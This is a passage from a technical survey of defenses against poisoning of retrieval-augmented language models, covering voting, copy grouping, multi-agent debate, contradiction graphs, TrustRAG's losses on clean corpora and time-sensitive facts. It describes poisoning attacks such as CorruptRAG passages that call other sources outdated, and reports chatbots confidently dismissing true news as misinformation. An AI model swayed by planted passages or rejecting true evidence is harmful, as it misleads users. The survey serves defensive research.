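The same study includes two simpler defenses, tested on SciFact and Natural Questions, where plain RAG had a mean ASR of 34%. One is an instruction to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, which lowered the ASR to 24%. The model's reasoning sometimes pointed out a contradiction, but the model endorsed the false claim anyway. Luo and colleagues found much the same with newer models.

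The other defense has the model classify the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous. If the set is classified as dangerous, the system prompts the model again to answer from memory alone. This lowered the ASR to 10%, so falling back on memory can work against Confundo-style passages, at least when the final prompt leaves out the suspicious text. But a single suspicious passage can make the system discard all the clean documents retrieved with it.

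## Does agreement among retrieved sources reveal a planted claim?

A model can't check a claim against its own knowledge if its training data didn't cover the subject, as with last week's news or an obscure drug. Comparing the retrieved documents with each other may still help. If four pages name one chief executive and a fifth names another, the fifth is more likely to be wrong, provided that the pages rely on independent sources and the attacker didn't write most of them.

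### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a system retrieves n sources, where n is odd, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that more than half of them are right is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sources out of n. For five sources that are each right 80% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five being right are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328. These add up to 0.94, which is the chance that the majority is right.

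That gain depends on where the five sources come from.

| The five sources | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 94% |
| Two with the same origin, three independent | 90% |
| Three with the same origin, two independent | 80% |
| One planted, four independent | 82% |
| Two planted, three independent | 51% |
| Three planted, two independent | 0% |

Three copies of one story always agree, so they decide the result, and the five sources are no more reliable than that story. With two planted passages, the correct answer wins only if all three honest sources are right, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³). With three planted passages, the attacker always wins. The table's figures are somewhat pessimistic about honest sources because they are based on every wrong source giving the same wrong answer, whereas honest sources often make different mistakes.

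### Sources that copy one another

News articles often share an origin. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles. Most of the matches they labelled were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

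The next experiment tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. The claims were about invented people, so the models couldn't judge them from knowledge learned in training. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
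|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two smaller models were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing three copies of it, and labeling the copies as coming from one source made no significant difference. With that label, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report. It apparently treated the label as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

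A system can instead group the copies before the model sees them and show one report from each group. In a simulated news stream where an attacker published each lie and ten copies of it, this lowered the share of lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4 points on average.

Accepting any claim that appears in two groups worked much worse. This rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims because a single missed copy looks like a second source. The detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

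The detector also missed every copy that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test of whether a later report contains new names and figures. The test caught 81 to 91% of reworded copies, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of the real articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

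*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model to trace each cited source to its "evidence root", the origin of its support for the claim. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two different roots, no matter how many websites they come from. This presumably works best when pages name their sources.

### Voting and searching again

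Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tried a simple vote. They split the retrieved passages into groups, had a model answer from each group separately, and took the most common answer. A false passage can then affect only its own group's answer.

They tested this on 1,500 Natural Questions with three kinds of false document written by GPT-3.5.

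| False document | Correct answers without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| An article supporting the false answer | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| A real passage with a few details changed | 27.3 | 30.7 |
| The false answer restated in ten ways | 23.7 | 29.0 |

The figures without voting match those Pan and colleagues report for GPT-3.5, which scored 37.1% on the clean corpus when reading ten passages. If that is the right comparison, voting recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to poisoning. Each group needs its own call to the model, so adding groups takes more computation.

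Trying to dilute false passages by giving the model more passages in one prompt had little effect and sometimes made things worse. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that a majority vote often amplifies misinformation when the retriever returns too much of it.

Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, looked for passages the attacker was less likely to have tampered with. If someone has altered Barack Obama's Wikipedia page to give a false birthplace, his mother's page may still give the right one. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate roughly ten very different questions with the same answer as the original and retrieved 100 passages for each. The question-answering model then answered the original question from each new set of passages.

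To choose among the answers, the system counted how many retrieved passages contained each one. If more than five contained the answer from the original search, the system kept that answer. Otherwise, it took a vote among the new searches' answers that passed the same test.

The simulated attacker replaced every mention of the right answer in 1 to 100 of the Wikipedia pages that the original search had found. At 100 pages, every passage from that search was false. On TriviaQA, the method then answered 33.2% of questions correctly, compared with 13.8% for the undefended system. The system had answered all of these questions correctly before the attack, so even with the method it got about two-thirds of them wrong. The largest gain on Natural Questions was 14 percentage points.

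Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question barely weakened PoisonedRAG, but these new questions change more than the wording and often lead to different pages. Weller and colleagues expect the method to work less well for subjects that few pages mention. The counting rule also can't distinguish a well-supported answer from a heavily planted one, because six planted passages with the same false answer would satisfy it.

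### One agent for each document

Retrieved documents can give different answers and all be correct. Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael I. Jordan the professor was born in 1956. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, a vote among the documents would discard the correct birth year of whichever man appeared in fewer of them.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MADAM-RAG, a system designed to keep both answers while removing false ones. It gives each document to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator, another copy of the model, then combines the answers and explains its choice. The agents receive this summary and can revise their answers. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds. In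 the Jordan example, the agents for 1963 and 1956 keep their answers because the dates refer to different people, while the agent whose document gives 1998 can't support that date.

They also built RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question comes with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support one of its valid answers and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. The table also covers the part of FaithEval in which documents contradict each other and only one answer is right.

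| Model and benchmark | No documents | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

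MADAM-RAG scored highest in every row, but its lead on RAMDocs was small, and TrustRAG did better there with Llama. The false documents in RAMDocs are fairly weak because they are real passages with the answer replaced by another name.

MADAM-RAG's performance still depends on how many false documents there are. In a test on 200 questions with two valid answers, each backed by one document, Wang and colleagues increased the number of documents supporting a false answer from one to three. The scores of plain RAG and Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed above both.

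### A graph of contradictions

RobustRAG, an earlier defense, also has the model answer from each passage separately. It then combines keywords or token probabilities from the answers, which loses much of the detail in a long answer. Its guarantee holds only while planted passages are a minority. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents, and the model then writes its final answer from the full text of the chosen documents.

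The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. If it replies that it doesn't know, the system drops that document as irrelevant.
2. A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It then finds the largest set of points with no lines between them.
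4. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one whose documents rank higher in the search results.

Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 form one set without contradictions, and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another. The system chooses the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

The main tests used planted instructions, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted facts. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Natural Questions when the attacker controls one of ten documents.

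| Method | No attack | Attacker's document ranked first | Attacker's document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Astute RAG | 59.0 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on the clean corpus and little under attack, but it was weaker when the attacker's document ranked first. This weakness matters when few documents contain an answer. In the five-passage example used for TrustRAG, ReliabilityRAG would drop the three pages that don't name OpenAI's chief executive. Of the remaining two, one names Altman and the other Cook, so ReliabilityRAG would keep whichever ranked higher.

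A high rank is hard to fake on the open web because search engine developers have fought manipulation for decades. In a company's document store, the rank may only measure how similar a passage is to the question, and an attacker can write a passage to maximise that similarity.

A newer filter, described by Quan, Gao and colleagues in *RAGSentinel* (2026), measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model, rather than comparing the text of answers, and removes the outliers. They point out that an attacker can defeat checks on agreement by planting several passages that support one another. But their own guarantee also requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents be planted.

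### Four designs under the same attack

In *Architecture Matters*, Samuel Korn tested whether designs that let sources disagree resist an attacker's best passages. All four systems used GPT-5 mini and answered the same 921 Natural Questions:

- Plain RAG read ten passages in one prompt.
- An agentic system could search repeatedly and decide when it had enough evidence.
- MADAM-RAG had one agent for each of ten passages.
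- A recursive language model received about 2,600 passages, taken from every Wikipedia article that a broad search had found. It wrote code to search and compare them, and called itself on selected portions.

Korn planted one passage per question, either a plain false statement or a passage from CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. CorruptRAG passages state that many outdated sources give the wrong answer and that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. The attack success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly on the clean corpus and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

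| Design | Clean accuracy | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

One planted passage in ten misled plain RAG on four questions out of five. Korn's selection guaranteed only that at least one of the ten passages retrieved from the clean corpus contained the right answer, so the planted passage may often have competed with only one or two correct passages rather than nine.

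When agents debated the sources in MADAM-RAG, CorruptRAG's argument about outdated sources worked no better than a plain false statement, possibly because the agents' answers left out the persuasive wording. But MADAM-RAG still gave the attacker's answer almost half the time, and it failed to settle on an answer for 41% of questions even when nobody had planted anything. The agentic system resisted CorruptRAG about as well without losing accuracy when there was no attack.

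Korn warns that these results may be unfair to MADAM-RAG. His version used a different model from the original and showed each agent the others' full answers instead of the aggregator's summary. Many agents may also have received passages that didn't answer the question, which would make agreement harder.

The recursive system resisted planted claims best, but it took about 80 seconds per question, compared with 11 for the agentic system and 6 for plain RAG. It may have done better because it compared passages more carefully or because it had many more genuine ones. Pan and colleagues found that extra passages don't dilute false ones, which supports the first explanation, although they tested older models with at most 100 passages. The comparison of the three systems covers only one model and one question set.

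### Memory as one more source

GPT-5 mini probably knew many of the answers in Korn's test, so some of its resistance may have come from memory. Weller and colleagues examined 20 TriviaQA questions that a system had answered correctly even though the attacker had altered every retrieved article. For 13 of them, no document contained the right answer, and the model had supplied it from memory.

It is tempting to count memory as an extra vote, but a model learns from much of the same web that the retriever searches. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the page and the model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the answer is right with probability

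0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If the model learned the answer from that same page, its answer always matches the page, and the probability stays at 0.80. A widespread error can therefore appear in both the documents and the model's memory. The outdated medical recommendations that Ahmed and colleagues collected are probably an example.

The model's memory is more independent of the attacker than retrieved passages are, because a passage planted after training can't change it. Counting memory as another source is therefore most useful against a recent attack on a fact that the model learned from reliable text. It adds little when the question is whether a long-standing claim is true.

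### When the minority is right

Suppose OpenAI appoints a new chief executive this morning. The retriever finds one news report naming the successor and four older pages naming Altman. Altman would probably win under Pan and colleagues' voting method, and ReliabilityRAG would remove the news report because it contradicts the larger group of pages. Counting the answer from the model's memory as a vote would add another vote for Altman.

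Metales and colleagues measured how many true claims such a rule can reject. Their system accepted a claim only after it appeared in two separate groups of reports, with no model judging the evidence. The rule accepted 80% of all true claims when 20% of them came from a single source, but only 22% when 80% of them did. It still accepted 43 to 46% of the copied lies in these runs.

By the afternoon, dozens of outlets might carry the story, and a simple count would favour the successor. But if they all reprinted the same agency report, a system that groups copies would still count them as one source against the older pages. Grouping stops an attacker from adding support for a false claim by copying it, but it also slows the acceptance of true news from a single agency.

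The first report of a change also resembles a CorruptRAG passage, because both claim that the other sources are out of date. The attack was much more effective than a simple false statement against both plain RAG and the agentic system, so that claim does influence models. A system that ignores the claim and follows the majority will keep naming Altman until enough other pages change.

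## What does distrust of retrieved text cost when the documents are right?

A poisoning defense is likely to mistakenly reject true reports that contradict older pages or the model's memory. Researchers can measure this error by running the defense on a corpus with no planted documents and recording how many retrieved documents it removes and how far accuracy falls. The fall in accuracy is a poor measure if the model can answer the questions from memory.

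### Why old question sets hide the cost

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo without documents on weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024. Accuracy was higher on the older quizzes and dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before the model's reported training cutoff. So a model trained a year later could answer questions from memory that had required fresh news in 2022. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO are even older, so models may be able to answer many of their questions from memory too.

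Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how a model's own memory can make up for missing documents. These are their accuracy percentages for a clean corpus.

| Model | Question set | Plain RAG | TrustRAG, cluster filter only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 71 | 70 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 71 | 65 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS-MARCO | 79 | 81 | 85 |
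| Mistral Nemo 12B | HotpotQA | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Natural Questions | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MS-MARCO | 82 | 79 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 82 | 76 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | MS-MARCO | 81 | 77 | 89 |

The cluster filter alone lowered accuracy in seven of the nine rows, by up to six points. Adding the second stage brought every score to at least the level of plain RAG. In that stage, the model also receives a note it wrote from memory, and for old trivia questions the note often contains the answer that a discarded document would have supplied. Judging from the last column alone, TrustRAG does not appear to reduce accuracy.

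### TrustRAG on invented news

Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA so that models can't answer its questions from memory. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional storylines of ten events each, with invented people, companies and places that the researchers checked against Wikipedia. To keep the plots from following real events, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible continuations after each event, and the program picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote news articles about every event.

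In one storyline, a blogger named Selvia Renek writes an investigative piece questioning where a company called Amber Glaze Delights gets its ingredients. One question identifies her only as the person who wrote that piece and asks what she doubted about a certification scheme. The model needs one article to identify her and another to find what she said about the scheme.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,157 of these questions, retrieving five articles per question from a collection of 1,440. They did the same with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. A second language model graded the answers. The results below are in percent, and neither corpus was poisoned.

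| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no documents | 3.28 | 37.20 |
| Accuracy, plain RAG | 29.13 | 49.10 |
| Accuracy, TrustRAG | 5.79 | 43.70 |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48 | 12.78 |

On NeoQA, with no attack in the corpus, Llama answered 38 questions correctly without documents and 337 with plain RAG. With TrustRAG it answered 67 correctly, so the defense reduced the gain from retrieval from 299 correct answers to 29.

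TrustRAG lost 5.4 points on HotpotQA, almost half of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added. It may have lost more of retrieval's benefit than that, since its prompts also seem to help a model recall answers from memory.

Jung and colleagues conclude that defenses of this type are impractical when a model depends on its documents. Their result is strong evidence about TrustRAG with this model and this kind of corpus, though NeoQA may be unusually difficult for a filter that looks for similar passages. GPT-4o wrote all 12 articles about each event from a single outline of 20 to 30 sentences. Unpoisoned articles about an event therefore resemble one another much as PoisonedRAG's passages do, which may be why the filter discarded so many of them.

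Real news might cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Metales and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of the articles in their sample had a near-identical copy at another outlet. A filter that treats similar wording as a sign of poisoning could remove both a news agency's report and its reprints, and those may be the only pages covering the story on its first day.

Jung and colleagues also ran TrustRAG on NeoQA under their own attack, which mixes false claims with harmless text so that the planted passages don't cluster. Accuracy was 9.1%, higher than on the clean corpus. TrustRAG removed only 55% of the retrieved documents in this test, probably because the planted passages broke up the clusters of honest articles. The harmless text may also have raised accuracy, since the model that wrote it for NeoQA was told to include facts supporting the right answer. TrustRAG still gave the attacker's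 answer to 23% of the questions.

### The filter or the knowledge check?

TrustRAG can lose a true document in its cluster filter or during consolidation. Only a loss during consolidation can result from comparing documents with the model's own knowledge. Jung and colleagues mainly blame the filter and call TrustRAG an "erasure-heavy" clustering defense, but their removal figure covers the whole system and doesn't separate the two stages.

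They varied the filter's threshold, which sets how similar the passages in a cluster must be before the filter removes them, so a higher threshold should spare more documents. These are some of the results for the clean NeoQA corpus.

| Threshold | Documents removed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 97.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.80 | 97.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.88 (default) | 91.5 | 5.8 |
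| 0.90 | 86.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 63.9 | 12.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.88 to 0.99 kept the filter from discarding 28% of the retrieved documents and more than doubled accuracy. The knowledge check was the same in both runs, so the filter must have caused at least that part of the accuracy loss.

TrustRAG still removed 64% at a similarity threshold of 0.99, and it is harder to tell which step was responsible. Separate news articles are rarely that similar, so the filter should have removed few of them, which suggests the consolidation step was responsible. But the filter also has a rule about shared wording, which may have removed articles whatever the threshold. Consolidation also rewrites the passages into new text, which makes removals at that step difficult to count, so the published figure may mostly reflect the filter.

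Accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of documents removed. At a threshold of 0.99, 36% of the documents and 36% of the accuracy gain from retrieval remained. Llama apparently used the remaining articles about as well as before. If the removal figure counts only documents removed by the filter, the knowledge check reduced accuracy only a little further.

That would make sense for invented events, because the articles can't contradict an answer the model doesn't have. Running TrustRAG on NeoQA with the filter switched off would settle the question.

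Some filters lower accuracy much less on a clean corpus. Jung and colleagues tested one that removes any document containing a close copy of the user's question. Accuracy fell by less than one point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and by about three on MS-MARCO. These question sets are old too, so the model may have made up for part of the loss by answering from memory. But the filter probably removes few legitimate documents anyway, because they seldom repeat a question word for word.

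### Keeping a document when unsure

TrustRAG's consolidation step keeps a passage only if it agrees with others. TRIS's third layer keeps a passage when the model is unsure, so it should remove nothing when the model has no closed-book answer.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested the system on ten questions about events after GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended. The third layer, the knowledge check, abstained every time and so dropped none of the 50 clean documents. Its abstentions let no planted passages through, because the first two layers had already removed all 30.

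Ten questions can't establish a low error rate. If the layer wrongly dropped documents on a quarter of such questions, it would still make no errors on ten of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The 50 documents add less evidence than 50 independent tests would, because a model that abstains on a question will keep all the documents for it.

The questions were also of the easiest kind. They concerned events the model had no information about, so it had no old answer that could conflict with the documents. Neither NeoQA nor these ten questions test facts that have changed since training.

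The clustering in TRIS's first layer discards many honest documents. In one set of tests with 50 retrieved passages per question, that layer removed an average of 17 on Natural Questions and 14 on HotpotQA. The attacker had planted only five per question, and about half of those survived, so the first two layers removed roughly 15 honest passages per question on Natural Questions and 12 on HotpotQA, out of about 45. With 30 or more honest passages left, the loss may not hurt the model's answers, but a system that retrieves only five passages has no such surplus.

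### Questions that need two documents

Removing accurate documents should do more damage when an answer depends on several of them. Suppose a filter keeps each of two necessary passages 80% of the time, independently, and no other passage contains the same facts. It then keeps both only 64% of the time (0.8²). Most NeoQA questions combine two facts in this way, as do HotpotQA questions.

Bin Munir and colleagues attribute TRIS's weak HotpotQA result to such losses in the third layer. On HotpotQA, its accuracy under attack was 16 points below that of plain RAG on the clean corpus, compared with 2 points below on Natural Questions and 6 on MS-MARCO.

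The comparison mixes accuracy lost to distrust with accuracy lost to poisoning, because only the TRIS figure comes from a poisoned corpus. With TRIS, the system still gave the attacker's answer to 14% of the HotpotQA questions. Another 28% of its answers were neither correct nor the attacker's, which is close to the 26% that plain RAG got wrong on the clean corpus. The remaining effect of the poisoning could therefore explain nearly all of the gap in accuracy.

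Another test by Bin Munir and colleagues counts against their explanation. When the planted passages reworded the question, turning on the third layer raised HotpotQA accuracy from 34% to 45%. It cut the average number of planted passages reaching the model from 2.55 to 1.22 per question, which evidently helped more than losing any genuine evidence hurt. The third layer made results worse against the simpler black-box attack, so its effect on these questions depends on what the attacker has planted. Running TRIS on a clean HotpotQA corpus would show how much its mistakes alone reduce accuracy.

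### Time and model calls

A defense also takes time on every question, even when no one has planted a document for it. Zhou and colleagues timed several systems with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of their three datasets.

| System | Model calls per question | Time, relative to plain RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 1 | 1 |
| TrustRAG, cluster filter only | 1 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Astute RAG | 3 | 1.7–2.0 |
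| TrustRAG, both stages | 3 | 2.1–2.3 |
| RobustRAG | 11 | 11–12 |

RobustRAG handles each passage separately, so it needs more computation as more passages are retrieved. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran it on 50 passages, it made 31 to 36 calls per question.

TRIS limits the added time by using its third layer only when the first two disagree, which happened on 21% of HotpotQA questions. With only the first two layers, a question took about 0.35 seconds. The third layer added 16 to 19 seconds under live retrieval, presumably because it had to evaluate 30 or more passages. That averages to between 3 and 4 extra seconds per question, but the whole delay falls on the roughly one question in five that reaches the third layer.

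### When the model is sure and out of date

Keeping documents when the model is unsure doesn't protect a true document if the model is confident in an outdated answer. This may happen even when its training data included the newer answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models, without documents, on facts with an older and a newer version. Each model sometimes preferred the older version but could produce the newer one when the prompt gave it a cue about time. This happened at rates of 4 to 10%, and the smallest model had the lowest rate. A check that asks for a closed-book answer without mentioning a date could therefore reject a true document that the model had the knowledge to confirm.

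In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 dismissed true evidence of the current date as fabricated. Its search tool was off, so the evidence must have come from the conversation itself. The incident didn't involve a poisoning defense, and one exchange isn't enough to show how often models reject true material or whether Gemini 3 would have treated retrieved pages the same way.

The other incident followed the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Journalists at *WIRED* asked several chatbots about it that morning. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused confusion. The search service Perplexity also denied the event and suggested misinformation as the source.

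Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism inferred that ChatGPT hadn't searched the web the first time, although these replies read as if the systems had seen the news and disbelieved it. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, CJR, 2026). Perplexity's spokesman told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and spent less computation on it.

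The Tow Center's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search, and by 5 January there was far more coverage to find. Neither account shows that ChatGPT or Perplexity retrieved true reports and rejected them, so the incident isn't evidence of that error. It does show that a closed-book answer can be confidently wrong on the morning of a major event. ChatGPT stated that Maduro was still in power, and a memory check would have compared the first true reports with that answer.

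## Can a model tell a genuine update from a false one?

A document that contradicts a model's memory may report a change that happened after training, or it may be false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether each claim was true at some time. If OpenAI really replaced Sam Altman, the old page and the new report would each be true for its own date, but the planted claim about Tim Cook was never true. Applying this rule requires already knowing the facts. Otherwise, a system has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often facts of this kind change, whether the document is newer than the model's training data, how it describes the change, and whether independent sources confirm it.

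### How long a fact stays true

Some facts, such as who runs a company, can change overnight, while others, such as a person's birthplace, never change. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict how long a fact will stay true, a task they call fact-duration prediction. They took the training examples from Wikidata, measuring the time from when one answer became true to when the next one did. The predictions were rough, with 65% falling within three years of the true duration on questions from real searches, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

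They then used the prediction to lower a model's confidence in answers that may have expired:

c_m = c · P(d ≥ m)

Here c is the model's original confidence, m is the time between its training and the question, and P(d ≥ m) is the predicted chance that the fact lasts at least that long.

Suppose someone asks who runs OpenAI a year after the model's training ended. The model's confidence in "Sam Altman" is 0.97, and the predictor gives an 80% chance that a chief executive stays that long (both figures are invented). The adjusted confidence is 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.78. This is below the threshold of 0.90, so the confidence rule now accepts a true report of a successor, which it would have rejected at 0.97. But it also accepts the planted passage about Cook, because the calculation doesn't use the document.

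A fact's changeability can be used to rule out an update but not to confirm one. For Barack Obama's birthplace, the chance that the fact still holds is 1, so the confidence stays at 0.97 and the rule rejects an altered page. A document may still correct a birthplace that the model had wrong from the start, and the rule should accept that correction if the model's original confidence was low.

Zhang and Choi tested the adjustment on 322 questions, using models trained on answers from 2018 and scoring them against the answers for 2021. By then, 157 of the answers had changed. A T5 model answering from memory fell from 36% correct to 17%. The adjustment cut the model's calibration error from 26.5 points to 13.1, but AUROC stayed at 77%, so the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

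A fixed threshold also transferred poorly from 2018 to 2021. At the same threshold, 55% of T5's accepted answers were correct in 2018 but only 27% in 2021, and the adjustment raised the 2021 figure only to 29%. For a second model, which read passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the adjustment raised that figure from 22% to 44%.

A system can also use the predicted duration to decide when to retrieve. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from memory unless the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed, in which case the system consulted a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. It answered 20.5% of questions correctly while retrieving for only 46% of them. Always consulting the 2021 copy gave 19.6%, a difference of about three questions.

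The method does not account for how long a fact had already been true when the model learned it. One test question was when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. In 2018 the answer was 2010, and the predictor estimated that it would stay correct for ten years. Only three years separated training from the question, so the method gave little reason to doubt the answer, but an eruption in March 2021 had made it wrong. Counting the ten years from 2010 would have given 2020, and so a reason for doubt. Counting from the start date would not help when a fact that usually lasts a decade changes after a year.

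### Which questions have changing answers?

Some later work addresses only whether an answer can change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each as "evergreen" or "mutable". A small classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.91 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1, 0.88 for the best of the other language models, and 0.64 for random guessing.

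Their results also show that a model's uncertainty about its answer correlates only weakly with whether the answer could change (0.17 to 0.35 across 11 models). A rule based on confidence therefore needs a separate estimate of whether the answer could change.

The classifier labelled some fixed facts as changeable, such as the area of Liechtenstein, and some changeable facts as fixed, such as the list of films a living actor has appeared in. The first error was about twice as common. In a poisoning defense, it removes protection from a fact that no document should be able to update, while the second error makes the system reject genuine updates.

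Questions whose answers change over time also distort tests of these defenses. The classifier marked 18% of a Natural Questions sample as mutable. For example, the reference answer for the next host of the Winter Olympics is Beijing, although by 2025 the correct answer was Milan, so a system that accepted the true update would be marked wrong.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". For example, the US presidency changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold never changes. The paper also marks questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them, so a system needs to know today's date and current events.

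Without examples in the prompt, six open models chose the correct class out of 12 for 29 to 40% of the questions, and came within one class for 60 to 76%. The reference labels came from another language model and matched human judgments 76% of the time. A defense could probably rely on such estimates to tell birthplaces from office-holders, but not to tell whether a post gets a new holder every year or every five years.

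### The document's date and the training cutoff

Suppose a model's training data ends in April 2023, and a passage dated March 2022 announces a new chief executive of OpenAI. The model would probably have learned of a real change that old, so its memory of a different chief executive counts against the passage. If the passage is dated 2024, the model's memory is not evidence for or against it. This check therefore cannot catch the planted passage about Cook.

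The comparison requires knowing the model's training cutoff, and asking the model is a poor way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to the developer | Measured drop in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
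| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

A system that relied on the training cutoff GPT-OSS-120B gives for itself would treat a false claim about 2022 as possible news, although the model had learned about that year. With OpenAI's cutoff, the system would instead count the model's lack of knowledge as evidence against true reports from early 2024, a period the model learned little about.

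Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers were worse for events after February 2023, and worse again for events after December 2024. Its average score, out of 2, was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two, and 0.05 after the second. It also declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period, so the score may understate what it knew. Either way, its failure to recall an event from 2024 would be weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

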